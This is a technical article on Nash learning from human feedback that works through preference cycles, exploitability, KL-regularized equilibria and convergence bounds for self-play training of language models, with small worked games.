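# Approximate Nash equilibria in learned preference games: how the error reaches the final policy

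## Preference games and the sources of approximation

Nash learning from human feedback trains language models on human comparisons, in which people see two answers to the same prompt and say which they prefer. The goal is a model that no rival beats more than half the time in such comparisons. In game theory, two players who both use this model are at a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither can gain by switching strategy. Actual training runs only get near the equilibrium, and they aim at the equilibrium of an estimate of people's preferences, because nobody knows the preferences exactly. People may therefore prefer a rival's answers more than half the time, and the larger the errors in training and in the estimate, the further above half that rate can be.

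Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues (2015), in *Contextual Dueling Bandits*, studied systems such as search engines, where a user's choice between two options is more reliable than a rating of one. They proposed looking for a randomized policy that beats or ties every other policy, which they named the von Neumann winner. Voting theorists call this a maximal lottery, as Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, later applied the idea to language models, gave the approach its current name and tested it on text summarization. Many other training methods for the same game followed.

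### From comparisons to a preference function

A policy, such as a language model, gives a probability distribution over responses for each prompt. For a fixed prompt, the preference function P(y ≻ y') is the probability that a randomly chosen judge prefers response y to response y'. The judge always prefers one of the two responses, so P(y ≻ y') + P(y' ≻ y) = 1, and by convention P(y ≻ y) = 1/2.

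Annotators supply only a finite number of comparisons, which developers use to fit a preference model P̂. Given a prompt and two responses, y and y', P̂ estimates P(y ≻ y'). During training, P̂ replaces the human judges.

The more common approach, reinforcement learning from human feedback, reduces the comparisons to a single reward score r(y) for each response. It usually relies on the Bradley–Terry model, which sets P(y ≻ y') = σ(r(y) − r(y')), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ). Such scores cannot represent a cycle. If most people prefer b to a, most prefer c to b, and most prefer a to c, the scores would have to satisfy r(b) > r(a), r(c) > r(b) and r(a) > r(c), which implies r(a) > r(a). Replacing the Bradley–Terry formula with another does not help. Liu, Long and colleagues proved in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) that if no two responses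 tie, a score that agrees with every majority exists if and only if there is no cycle.

Cycles can arise even when every individual is consistent. Let one third of the population rank the responses c, b, a from best to worst, another third b, a, c, and the rest a, c, b. Then two thirds prefer b to a, two thirds prefer c to b, and two thirds prefer a to c.

How often this happens is less clear. Liu, Long and colleagues drew the shares of the six possible rankings of three responses at random and got a cycle about 6% of the time. They also proved that if each person's ranking is random, the probability of at least one cycle approaches one exponentially fast as the number of responses grows. Real judges agree more than that, so the result shows that disagreement can produce cycles, not how often it usually does. AI judges, which often replace human ones, provide some direct evidence. *LFQA-HP-1M*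 (2026) reports how often three models contradicted themselves in a cycle when comparing long answers to questions: 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. These figures measure inconsistency within each judge, not disagreement between people.

### The game and its equilibrium

In the preference game, each of two players picks a policy. A player who picks π against π' receives the win rate P(π ≻ π'), which is the average of P(y ≻ y') over prompts, responses y from π, and responses y' from π'. The two payoffs add up to one, so the game is constant-sum. It is also symmetric, because both players choose from the same policies and the same rule determines their payoffs.

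These two properties are enough to show that an equilibrium exists. Subtract 1/2 from the win rate and call the result the margin, A(π, π') = P(π ≻ π') − 1/2. Swapping the players flips its sign. If the number of possible responses is finite, as it is for a language model with a limit on answer length, von Neumann's minimax theorem applies:

max over π of min over π' of A(π, π') = min over π' of max over π of A(π, π').

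Both sides equal a common value v. The sign flip also makes the right-hand side the negative of the left-hand side, so v = −v and v must be zero. Some policy π* therefore has a margin of at least zero against every opponent, which means P(π* ≻ π') ≥ 1/2 for all π'. If both players use π*, neither can gain by switching.

The argument holds whether or not the preferences contain cycles. If one response beats every other response by a majority, the equilibrium always gives that response. Liu, Long and colleagues showed that if there is no such response and there are no ties, the equilibrium has to randomize. A cycle alone does not force randomization. In their example with four responses, three form a cycle but the fourth beats all of them, so the equilibrium always gives the fourth.

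The guarantee covers the win rate, which is an average over prompts and judges. In *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026) argue that two policies with similar win rates can differ greatly in how badly they fail on particular prompts or for particular groups, and they change the payoff to account for this. The bounds for the ordinary game do not cover these differences.

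### A game with three responses

A small game illustrates the definitions. *COMAL* (Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues, 2026) used it to test training methods. The game has one prompt and three responses, a, b and c, with P(b ≻ a) = P(c ≻ b) = 0.9 and P(a ≻ c) = 0.8. Each row below gives the probability that the response on the left wins.

| | against a | against b | against c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
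| b | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| c | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

Every response loses heavily to one of the others, so the equilibrium must mix. Let it give a, b and c with probabilities p_a, p_b and p_c. No response can win more than half the time against an equilibrium policy. But the policy wins exactly half the time against itself, so every response that it uses must win exactly half the time too. In terms of margins, this gives three equations:

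- for a: −0.4 p_b + 0.3 p_c = 0
- for b: 0.4 p_a − 0.4 p_c = 0
- for c: −0.3 p_a + 0.4 p_b = 0

The second equation gives p_a = p_c, and either of the others gives p_b = ¾ p_c. Since the probabilities add up to one, the only equilibrium is (4/11, 3/11, 4/11), or about (0.364, 0.273, 0.364). Response b gets the least weight because the contest between a and c is the closest of the three.

The uniform policy gives each response one third of the time. Averaging each row of the table shows that a beats this policy with probability 0.467, b with 0.5 and c with 0.533. An opponent who always answers c therefore wins slightly more than half the time.

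The same three averages show how a reward score ranks the responses in a cycle. With unlimited data and a free choice of score for each response, a Bradley–Terry fit ranks responses by their average win rate against the responses in the comparison data, as Halpern and colleagues explain in their survey. If the data contain a, b and c equally often, c gets the highest score. A policy that only maximizes the score would always answer c, and a would beat it 80% of the time.

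No population of judges with consistent rankings could produce these probabilities. Each ranking can agree with at most two of the three preferences around a cycle, so the three probabilities could sum to at most 2, but here they sum to 2.6. The game is a stress test for algorithms and bounds and doesn't realistically model human opinion.

### Measuring the distance from equilibrium

The exploitability of a policy is the win rate of its strongest opponent, minus one half:

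ε(π) = max over π' of P(π' ≻ π) − 1/2.

Exploitability is zero exactly when π is an equilibrium, and it is at most 1/2. No opponent does better than the best one that gives a single response per prompt, because an average over responses cannot exceed the best of them. For the uniform policy above, that response is c and the exploitability is 0.533 − 0.5 = 0.033. For the policy that always answers c, the exploitability is 0.3.

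Many papers use the duality gap instead. It adds up what each of the two players could gain by deviating:

max over π' of P(π' ≻ π) − min over π'' of P(π ≻ π'').

When both players use the same policy, the two possible gains are equal, so the duality gap is twice the exploitability. The uniform policy has a duality gap of 0.067.

An ε-equilibrium is usually defined as a policy whose exploitability is at most ε, but some papers measure the error differently. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback*, limit the duality gap instead, and Dudík and colleagues let payoffs run from −1 to 1. Both conventions double the number for the same policy. An error of 0.1 therefore means that the strongest opponent wins at most 55% of the time under either of them, compared with 60% under the first definition.

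Since an opponent can adapt to each prompt separately, a language model's exploitability is the average of its exploitability on individual prompts. An average of 0.02 could come from 0.02 on every prompt, or from 0.4 on 5% of prompts and zero on the rest.

### The regularized game

Most training methods add a penalty that keeps the policy close to a reference policy π_ref, usually the model from which training starts. The penalty uses the KL divergence, which measures in nats how far one probability distribution is from another:

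KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ π(y) ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)), summed over responses y.

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are equal, and infinite if π can produce a response that π_ref never produces. In the three-response game, the equilibrium is 0.0086 nats from the uniform policy, while the policy that always answers c is ln 3 ≈ 1.10 nats away.

In the regularized game, each player pays β times the KL divergence of their own policy from the reference policy, and the payoff becomes

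P(π ≻ π') − β KL(π‖π_ref) + β KL(π'‖π_ref).

Munos and colleagues proved that this game has exactly one equilibrium. They give two reasons for wanting the penalty: the preference model may be more accurate on responses like those of the reference policy, and the reference policy may be known to be safe. (They write τ for β. Other papers write α or 1/η, although η more often means the step size, which controls how far each training update moves the policy.)

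The regularized equilibrium π_β satisfies

π_β(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(P(y ≻ π_β)/β).

The regularized equilibrium π_β takes the reference policy and raises the probability of responses that do well against π_β itself. The adjustment is stronger when β is smaller. With a uniform reference policy in the three-response game, a very large β leaves the policy almost uniform, with an exploitability close to 0.033. As β falls toward zero, the policy approaches (4/11, 3/11, 4/11). For any positive β, the regularized equilibrium differs from the unregularized one unless the reference policy is already the unregularized equilibrium, so in general it does not win at least half the time against every opponent.

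### Coverage

A preference model can be accurate on the comparisons that annotators made and wrong about others. Coverage describes how well the data include the responses on which a guarantee depends. For a given pair of responses, *Beyond Pessimism* (Zhang, Chen and Jiang, 2026) divides the squared disagreement between two candidate preference models on that pair by their average squared disagreement on the data, then takes the largest ratio over all choices of the two models. If this ratio is small, models that agree on the data must also nearly agree on the pair. The data provide almost no information about the pair when the ratio is huge.

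Cui and Du (2022), in *When is Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Game Solvable?*, showed that the data must cover the equilibrium and every case in which one player keeps to it while the other deviates, a condition called unilateral coverage. Comparisons between responses that the equilibrium policy would give are not enough, because exploitability depends on what an opponent could do with any other response. In the example with four responses, confirming that the fourth is the equilibrium requires comparing it with each of the other three, but not comparing those three with each other.

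Even this is demanding for language models, because the deviating player may use any text. Munos and colleagues argue that a preference model depends less than a reward model on which responses the annotators saw, because it compares two responses directly. They add that some dependence remains with finite data.

### Where the errors come from

Six things can separate the final policy from an equilibrium of the true preference game.

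1. Training stops after too few iterations. Standard methods also tend to come with guarantees for the average iterate, the equal mixture of all policies met during training, whereas developers deploy the last iterate, the policy after the final update. The difference can be large. In the three-response game, Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues found that three common methods circled and moved away from the equilibrium.

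2. The updates are inexact. Many methods define the next policy as the solution of an optimization problem, but in practice training takes only a few gradient steps toward that solution. Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025), in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*, point out that these small discrepancies accumulate.

3. Sampling adds noise. An update needs the win rate of each response against the current policy, and training can only estimate it from a limited number of samples. Noise of this kind can leave an error floor, a part of the bound that more iterations do not remove.

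4. The KL penalty moves the target. A perfect solver for the regularized game still returns the regularized equilibrium, whose exploitability in the original game is usually positive.

5. Subproblems remain partly unsolved. One way to get rid of the penalty's bias is to solve a sequence of regularized games, each time making the latest solution the new reference policy. *COMAL* takes this route. Each game in the sequence then has an inner tolerance, the error that the method allows before it moves on to the next.

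6. The preference model is wrong. Suppose that P̂ gets two of the three comparisons in the small game right but puts the probability that a beats c at 0.6 instead of 0.8. Its equilibrium is (4/9, 1/9, 4/9), with an exploitability of zero according to P̂. Under the true preferences, a beats this policy 58.9% of the time.

Published bounds usually cover only some of these errors. For example, Zhang and colleagues bound the duality gap of a policy after T updates on n comparisons by the sum of a statistical term that shrinks roughly like 1/n and an optimization term that shrinks like 1/√T. They measure the gap in the regularized game, so their bound does not include the bias from the KL penalty.

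## Choose the error measure

Published guarantees use different measures of a trained policy's error. Munos and colleagues bound its KL divergence from the regularized equilibrium. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues, 2025) bounds its exploitability in the regularized game, and Zhou and colleagues bound both. A developer usually wants to know instead how often people would prefer a rival's answers. A published bound can be used for this only if bounding its error measure also bounds that rate.

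### Distance from equilibrium in the original game

The total variation distance (TV) between two policies is the amount of probability that has to move to turn one into the other. It equals half the sum of |π(y) − π'(y)| over all responses and ranges from zero to one.

A policy π at distance d from an equilibrium π* has an exploitability of at most d. The win rate of any opponent π' against π is the average of P(π' ≻ y) over the responses y that π gives. These values lie between zero and one, so moving probability d changes the average by at most d. No opponent beats π* more than half the time, so none can beat π with probability above 1/2 + d.

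Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, limits the total variation distance to the square root of half the KL divergence. It holds for the divergence in either direction. Together:

ε(π) ≤ TV(π, π*) ≤ √(KL(π*‖π)/2).

For the uniform policy in the three-response game, the three quantities are 0.033, 0.061 and 0.065. Because of the square root, using KL divergence to guarantee an exploitability of 0.01 requires a much smaller divergence, at most 0.0002 nats.

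A policy can have small exploitability and still be far from the equilibrium. Suppose there are only two responses, a and b, and P(b ≻ a) = 0.51. The equilibrium always answers b. A policy that always answers a loses 51% of the time, so its exploitability is only 0.01, but its total variation distance from the equilibrium is 1 and its KL divergence from it is infinite. Near-ties like this are common among language model responses, since two texts can differ by only a comma. Small exploitability therefore shows that no opponent can beat the policy much more than half the time, but not that training found the equilibrium.

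### Distance and exploitability in the regularized game

Write ε_β(π) for the exploitability of π in the regularized game, which is the payoff of the strongest opponent minus one half:

ε_β(π) = max over π' of [P(π' ≻ π) − β KL(π'‖π_ref)] + β KL(π‖π_ref) − 1/2.

Here distance and exploitability are tied together much more tightly, and one identity is enough to show it. Let ν be the policy with ν(y) = π_ref(y) exp(P(y ≻ π)/β)/Z, where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and averaging over the responses of an opponent π' gives

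P(π' ≻ π) − β KL(π'‖π_ref) = β ln Z − β KL(π'‖ν).

The left side is the part of the payoff that the opponent controls. The right side is largest when π' = ν, so ν is the best response to π, and any other opponent earns exactly β KL(π'‖ν) less. An opponent who copies π earns exactly one half. The best response must therefore earn β KL(π‖ν) more than that:

ε_β(π) = β KL(π‖ν).

Zhang and colleagues prove this equality for KL-regularized games in general, and Tiapkin and colleagues use it to show that their training method converges.

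The regularized equilibrium π_β is its own best response. Playing π against it therefore costs β KL(π‖π_β), and since the two payoffs add up to one, π_β gains the same amount against π. The strongest opponent does at least as well as π_β, so ε_β(π) ≥ β KL(π‖π_β). How much better it does also follows from the identity, because π_β falls short of the best response by β KL(π_β‖ν):

ε_β(π) = β KL(π‖π_β) + β KL(π_β‖ν).

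It remains to bound the last term. Both π_β and ν multiply the reference policy by the exponential of a score, and the two scores for a response, P(y ≻ π_β)/β and P(y ≻ π)/β, differ by at most TV(π, π_β)/β. The KL divergence between two such policies is at most half the square of the largest difference in scores, a standard lemma that Zhang and colleagues use for the same purpose. Applying Pinsker's inequality to the result gives

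β KL(π‖π_β) ≤ ε_β(π) ≤ (β + 1/(4β)) KL(π‖π_β).

With β = 0.1, the two factors are 0.1 and 2.6. The uniform policy in the three-response game is 0.0071 nats from the regularized equilibrium, so its regularized exploitability must lie between 0.0007 and 0.018. The exact value is 0.0037. Zhou and colleagues prove an upper bound that grows with the square of the number of possible responses, which is extremely large for a language model. The upper bound above does not include the number of responses.

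The near-tie between a and b shows a drawback of this correspondence. With β = 0.1 and a uniform reference policy, the regularized equilibrium answers b only 52.5% of the time. Always answering b is the exact equilibrium of the original game, yet its regularized exploitability is 0.064, close to the 0.074 for always answering a. Nearly all of each figure comes from the penalty for leaving the reference policy, and only the 0.01 difference between them reflects what the judges prefer.

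### Win rates against a given opponent

Rearranging the definition of ε_β(π) gives a bound on the win rate of any opponent π' in the original game:

P(π' ≻ π) ≤ 1/2 + ε_β(π) + β KL(π'‖π_ref) − β KL(π‖π_ref).

The guarantee weakens as the opponent moves away from the reference policy. An opponent no further from the reference policy than π wins with probability at most 1/2 + ε_β(π), and each additional nat of distance raises this bound by β. For example, an opponent that answers like the reference policy but keeps only the best tenth of its responses, measured by probability mass, is ln 10 ≈ 2.3 nats away. With β = 0.1, the bound on its win rate is 23 percentage points higher than the bound for the reference policy. With β = 0.01, the difference is only 2.3 points.

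The worst case is an opponent who always gives one response y. Its KL divergence from the reference policy is ln(1/π_ref(y)), which equals the logarithm of the number of responses if the reference policy is uniform. Zhou and colleagues use this worst case to show that the duality gap of the original game exceeds that of the regularized game by at most 2β ln|Y|, where |Y| is the number of responses. They set β so that this term equals half of the error they are willing to accept. For long responses, the worst-case term can easily exceed one half, which makes the bound uninformative.

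The worst-case bound can also be far above the actual exploitability. With β = 0.1 and a uniform reference policy, the regularized equilibrium of the three-response game is about (0.337, 0.283, 0.379). Its strongest opponent in the original game always answers c. The graded guarantee limits this opponent to a win rate of 0.609, which corresponds to an exploitability of 0.11, but the actual win rate is 0.512.

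The identity for best responses explains the difference. The graded guarantee is exact for the best response and overstates the win rate of any other opponent by β KL(π'‖ν). Here the best response is the regularized equilibrium itself, which already answers c 37.9% of the time, so the overstatement is 0.1 × ln(1/0.379) ≈ 0.097. Putting this term back gives the exact bias that the KL penalty causes:

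ε(π_β) = β [max over y of ln(π_β(y)/π_ref(y)) − KL(π_β‖π_ref)].

The bias is β times the amount by which the largest log-ratio between the two policies exceeds the average. The log-ratio is 0.129 for response c and 0.007 on average, which gives a bias of 0.012. Lowering β to 0.01 reduces the exploitability to about 0.0009, compared with a worst-case bound of 0.011. The formula is more useful for explaining the bias than for measuring it, because it requires an exact regularized equilibrium and, for a language model, a maximum over every possible text.

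The table compares four policies in this game, again with β = 0.1. TV is the distance from the original equilibrium.

| Policy (a, b, c) | Exploitability | TV | Regularized exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original equilibrium (4/11, 3/11, 4/11) | 0 | 0 | 0.0009 |
| Regularized equilibrium (0.337, 0.283, 0.379) | 0.012 | 0.026 | 0 |
| Uniform | 0.033 | 0.061 | 0.0037 |
| Always c | 0.300 | 0.636 | 0.305 |

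Someone who looked only at the last column would prefer the regularized equilibrium to the original one and would underestimate the exploitability of the uniform policy by a factor of nine.

There is a second way back to the original game, through distance. Any policy π is at most TV(π, π_β) more exploitable than π_β, by the same averaging argument as before. Combining this with Pinsker's inequality and the lower bound on ε_β(π) gives

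ε(π) ≤ ε(π_β) + √(ε_β(π)/(2β)).

If the regularized exploitability is 0.0001 in the three-response game, this bound is 0.035, much smaller than the worst-case 0.11. If the exploitability is 0.01, the square root alone is 0.22, and the graded guarantee is the better choice. Both bounds hold, so a developer can use the smaller one.

A bound on the KL divergence in the other direction, KL(π_β‖π), such as the one Munos and colleagues give, also limits the duality gap of the original game, although Zhou and colleagues consider it unclear whether such a bound does so for either game. Pinsker's inequality bounds the distance between the two policies using the KL divergence in either direction, so the exploitability in the original game is at most ε(π_β) + √(KL(π_β‖π)/2).

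### What a small exploitability implies about the answers

A policy's exploitability limits how often any other policy can beat it. A developer may also want to know whether the policy gives good answers, which depends on how decisively good answers beat the alternatives.

Suppose that one response y° beats every other response by a margin of at least m, so that P(y° ≻ y) ≥ 1/2 + m. An opponent who always gives y° ties whenever π gives y° as well, and otherwise wins with probability at least 1/2 + m. Its overall win rate is at least 1/2 + m(1 − π(y°)). If π is an ε-equilibrium, this cannot exceed 1/2 + ε, so

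1 − π(y°) ≤ ε/m.

With ε = 0.01 and m = 0.2, at most 5% of the probability goes to other responses. In the near-tie, m = 0.01, so the bound is 1 and rules out nothing. As ε goes to zero, the bound recovers the result of Liu and colleagues that when one response beats all others, the exact equilibrium always gives that response.

The exact result is much less sensitive to the size of the margins. In *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied games whose payoff is a function of the preference probability instead of the probability itself. They proved that the equilibrium always selects such a winner if and only if the payoff for a majority is never lower than for a tie, and the payoff for a minority is always lower than for a tie. A preference model that gets every majority right but shrinks all the margins would therefore leave the selection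 unchanged. An approximate solver could still miss the winner, because if the model turns a true 70% into 51%, any policy is compatible with an ε of 0.01 in the model's game.

Few prompts have one best response. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a request to summarize the French Revolution. Perhaps no single summary beats all the others, but each one in a group of good summaries beats every summary outside the group. Voting theorists call the smallest such group the Smith set. If no two responses tie, the exact equilibrium uses only responses from this set. Shi and colleagues extend this property to a family of other payoffs.

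The margin bound extends to groups of responses. Let S be a group of responses, and let B be a group of bad responses that lose to every member of S by at least m. Assume that no response outside S beats a member of S. Suppose an opponent plays the equilibrium of the game restricted to S. This opponent beats responses in B by at least m and at least ties against all others. An ε-equilibrium therefore gives responses in B at most ε/m of its probability. This version is more useful for text because a good answer does not have to clearly beat its own trivial variants. If good answers beat bad ones 80% of the time, so m is 0.3, an ε of 0.01 limits bad answers to 3.3%.

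These bounds require the exploitability in the original game, because a regularized equilibrium can favor a clearly worse answer if the reference policy does. Suppose answer b beats answer a 70% of the time, β = 0.1, and the reference policy chooses answer a ten times as often as answer b. The penalty game multiplies the odds of b by e² ≈ 7.4, which is too little to offset the 10-to-1 odds against it, so the exact regularized equilibrium still chooses answer a 57.5% of the time.

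### Averages over prompts

All the inequalities above also hold for averages over prompts, but an average can hide severe failures. A policy with an average exploitability of 0.01 could have zero exploitability on 98% of prompts and still face responses that beat its answers every time on the other 2%.

The margin bound weakens in a similar way. Suppose half of the prompts have a response that beats all others by at least 0.1, and the average exploitability over all prompts is 0.01. If all of the error falls on the prompts with such a winner, their average exploitability is 0.02, and up to 20% of the probability on those prompts could go to responses other than the winner.

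The average error also depends on the mix of prompts. If a type of prompt is five times as common in deployment as in the data used for the bound, its contribution to the average can grow fivefold.

### The equilibrium as a maximal lottery

For a single prompt, the exact equilibrium is a maximal lottery, with the responses as candidates and the judges as voters. Maura-Rivero and colleagues proved that this also holds when some judges are indifferent, provided those judges choose at random. Arrow's theorem says that with three or more candidates, no deterministic voting rule can meet all three of these conditions: respect unanimous preferences, ignore irrelevant candidates and avoid a dictator. The maximal lottery interpretation is attractive because maximal lotteries satisfy versions of these conditions for randomized choices, and under some technical assumptions they are the only rule that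 does.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues argue that Nash learning methods approximate maximal lotteries and so inherit their properties. They tested this on Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, by training it to name a favorite color. In one simulated population, two of every five people ranked the colors red, green, blue, and three ranked them blue, red, green. Ordinary training on a reward score led the model to answer red almost always, while a self-play method led it to answer blue, the majority's first choice.

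The experiment set the KL penalty to zero and mixed uniformly chosen colors into each batch to keep the model exploring. Blue beats each of the other colors by a margin of only 0.1, so a policy with an exploitability of 0.01 could have given the wrong answer 10% of the time. A KL penalty would have moved the policy further from blue. With β = 0.1 and a uniform reference policy, the exact regularized equilibrium answers blue 64% of the time, red 31% and green 5%, even though everyone in the population prefers red to green.

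Some properties of exact equilibria, but not all, carry over to ε-equilibria with no loss. One is reinforcement: if two separate populations have the same maximal lottery, so does the combined population. If a policy has exploitability of at most ε in each population, the same bound holds in the combined population, because an opponent's win rate there is the weighted average of its win rates in the two. Removing responses that the policy never gives also can't increase its exploitability, since it only takes options away from opponents.

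If every judge ranks the responses consistently and prefers y to z, a maximal lottery never gives z, but an ε-equilibrium π may. Consider an opponent that copies π but answers y wherever π would answer z. Each judge who prefers z to a third response also prefers y to it, so the replacement never lowers the opponent's win rate against any response, and it raises the win rate against z from 1/2 to 1. The opponent therefore wins at least 1/2 + π(z)²/2 of the time. Since no opponent can win more than 1/2 + ε of the time against an ε-equilibrium, π(z) ≤ √(2ε). At ε = 0.01, this bound allows the policy to give an answer that every judge considers worse than another one up to 14% of the time.

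For near-duplicates, by contrast, the approximate property is better behaved than the exact one. Halpern and colleagues explain that adding an exact copy of a response does not affect a maximal lottery, but adding an almost exact copy can, however close it is. For example, if b beats everything and a new response b' beats b 50.1% of the time but otherwise performs like b, all the probability moves from b to b'. Yet the exploitability of always answering b rises only to 0.001. In general, if the new response's win rates are all within δ of an existing response's, the old policy's exploitability rises by at most δ.

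Participation, the property that nobody gets a worse outcome by voting, does not carry over to approximate equilibria. Many policies can be ε-equilibria of the same game, and a solver may return any of them. In the near-tie between a and b, every policy is a 0.01-equilibrium, so the solver could switch from b to a after a new judge who prefers b joins the population.

We can also evaluate a method by how much people value its responses, although comparisons only partly reveal this. Suppose each judge assigns every response a reward between 0 and 1 and chooses y over y' with probability σ(s(r(y) − r(y'))), where a larger s makes choices follow the rewards more closely. Halpern and colleagues report that for large s, the best possible average reward is at most about s/2 times the average reward of a maximal lottery. No method that uses one anonymous comparison per judge can guarantee a better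 factor.

An approximate version follows from the shape of σ. When y has the higher reward, the curve lies above a straight line with a slope of about 1/2, and when it has the lower reward, above one with a slope of s/4. An opponent who always gives the best response y therefore beats π by a margin of at least about W(y)/2 − (s/4)W(π), where W is the average reward. If π is an ε-equilibrium, this margin is at most ε, and so

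W(y) ≤ (s/2) W(π) + 2ε, approximately.

The error lowers the exact guarantee on average reward by at most 2ε. Halpern and colleagues add that the same factor holds for the regularized equilibrium, for any reference policy and any β, if the comparison is with policies no further from the reference policy than the equilibrium itself. Against these opponents, the penalty adds no bias to the graded guarantee, so the same argument applies with ε_β(π) in place of ε.

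## Bound the error of self-play without a penalty

The simplest way to approximate an equilibrium of the original game is self-play without a reference policy. In each round the policy plays against a copy of itself, and an update raises the probability of the responses that did well. This avoids the bias that a KL penalty would cause, and a short argument bounds the exploitability directly. However, the bound applies to the average iterate and assumes accurate updates.

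### The multiplicative weights update

Let K be the number of possible responses to a prompt, and let training start from a policy π₁. The multiplicative weights update sets

π_{t+1}(y) = π_t(y) exp(η P(y ≻ π_t)) / Z_t,

where Z_t makes the probabilities add up to one. This is the best response from the regularized game with the current policy in place of the reference policy and 1/η in place of β. A small step size η therefore keeps each policy close to the previous one, but nothing ties the policy to its starting point.

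In the three-response game, one update with η = 1 turns the uniform policy into (0.322, 0.333, 0.345).

The *regret* after T rounds is the amount by which the best single response would have outscored the policies that actually played. A policy wins half the time against its own copy, so

R_T = max over y of Σ P(y ≻ π_t) − T/2, summed over the T rounds.

Because the average iterate π̄ is an equal mixture of the T policies, an opponent's win rate against it is the average of its win rates against them. Dividing the regret by T gives

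ε(π̄) = R_T/T.

Bounding the regret is therefore enough. Freund and Schapire published the standard argument in 1999. It follows the KL divergence from an arbitrary opponent π' to the current policy. Taking the logarithm of the update and averaging over the responses of π' gives

KL(π'‖π_{t+1}) = KL(π'‖π_t) − η P(π' ≻ π_t) + ln Z_t.

Hoeffding's lemma, a standard inequality for random quantities between zero and one, limits ln Z_t to η/2 + η²/8, because the responses of π_t win half the time on average. Rearranging,

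η [P(π' ≻ π_t) − 1/2] ≤ KL(π'‖π_t) − KL(π'‖π_{t+1}) + η²/8.

If π' wins by a clear margin, the update must move the policy closer to π', so π' cannot keep winning by that margin forever. Adding up all T rounds cancels every KL term except the first and the last, and the last is never negative. After division by ηT,

P(π' ≻ π̄) ≤ 1/2 + KL(π'‖π₁)/(ηT) + η/8.

If π₁ is uniform, the KL divergence is at most ln K. The step size η = √(8 ln K/T) then gives the smallest bound:

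ε(π̄) ≤ √(ln K/(2T)).

With three responses and a step size of 0.04, self-play takes about 5,500 rounds to reach an exploitability of 0.01. Halving the target exploitability quadruples the number of rounds.

For a language model, ln K is proportional to the maximum length of an answer. If answers have up to 500 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, ln K is about 5,760, and the same target takes 29 million rounds. The version with KL(π'‖π₁) is more useful here. An opponent that keeps only the best tenth of the initial model's responses has a KL of 2.3 nats, so 11,500 rounds are enough to guarantee that it wins at most 51% of the time. That is still far more rounds than anyone runs, and the longest runs in the *COMAL* experiments had 42.

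### Inexact updates

Real training does not reach the exact update. Suppose that each round instead produces

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y) exp(η P(y ≻ π_t) + e_t(y)), with |e_t(y)| ≤ ξ for every response.

The error can reduce what the update adds to the responses of π' by ξ, and it can raise ln Z_t by another ξ. The per-round inequality therefore gains a term of 2ξ, which becomes 2ξ/η after the division:

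ε(π̄) ≤ ln K/(ηT) + η/8 + 2ξ/η.

If the update itself is exact but uses win rates that are off by up to δ, then ξ = ηδ and the extra term is 2δ for any step size. A fixed error in the log-probabilities behaves differently. It acts like a payoff error of ξ/η, so smaller steps magnify it. The best step size balances the three terms and gives

ε(π̄) ≤ √(ln K/(2T) + ξ).

As T grows, the bound falls only to √ξ. An error floor of 0.01 requires ξ = 0.0001, so every response's probability must be accurate to within about 0.01%. The log-probability of a 500-token answer is a sum of 500 terms, and if each is off by 0.001 nats in the same direction, ξ is 0.5. The bound is then above 0.7, which makes it vacuous.

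The term 2ξ/η can't be improved in general. Suppose b beats a by a margin m, and in every round the error raises the log-probability of a by ξ and lowers that of b by ξ. The exact update would raise the log-odds of b by ηm, but the errors lower them by 2ξ. If m is just below 2ξ/η, training converges to always answering a, which has exploitability m.

This example needs an error that points the same way in every round, because random errors largely cancel. Suppose a developer estimates the win rate of each response from a single comparison with a fresh answer from π_t. Each estimate is either 0 or 1, so it can be far off, but it is correct on average. The standard regret bound still holds for the estimated payoffs, and a second application of Hoeffding's lemma bounds the accumulated noise. The expected exploitability of π̄ is then at most 3√(ln K/(2T)). Reaching the same bound as without noise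 requires nine times as many rounds, but the bound still goes to zero as T grows. Exploitability stays above zero when the errors recur, for example because the network cannot represent the update or the optimizer always stops short of it.

### What the training methods assume about each update

*Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) turns the update into a regression problem. The method, SPPO, samples responses from π_t and trains the next policy π with a squared loss so that ln(π(y)/π_t(y)) matches η P(y ≻ π_t) − ln Z_t. If the network can represent the exact update (realizability) and each round finds it, the duality gap of the average iterate shrinks like 1/√T. The theorem therefore covers only runs with zero regression error (ξ = 0).

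The algorithm they trained makes two further approximations. It estimates the win rates from a few sampled responses and replaces ln Z_t with η/2. Replacing ln Z_t adds little error when the step size η is small, because ln Z_t always lies between η/2 and η/2 + η²/8.

Swamy and colleagues independently developed a method with almost the same name, Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPO), also in 2024. As Wu and colleagues describe it, SPO reduces the preference game to online learning, so any algorithm whose regret grows more slowly than T can supply the updates. The equation ε(π̄) = R_T/T then gives the guarantee. When each prompt gets a single answer, one version of SPO is exactly the multiplicative weights update. Swamy and colleagues approximated it with standard reinforcement learning algorithms on robotics and game tasks. To account for inexact updates, the guarantee needs a bound on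 the regret that those algorithms actually achieve.

Direct Nash Optimization (Rosset and colleagues, 2024) fits the difference between the win rates of two responses, which removes Z_t. It uses a cross-entropy loss, and its theory bounds the error from fitting each update to a finite sample. According to Liu and colleagues, the theory also assumes that the log-ratio between the trained policies and the reference policy stays bounded. Rosset and colleagues trained a version with a different loss, that of direct preference optimization (DPO), which pushes the predicted probability that the better response wins toward one. In the theoretical version, the target is σ of the difference between two win rates, which can't exceed σ(1) ≈ 0.73. The theoretical guarantee therefore doesn't apply to the trained version.

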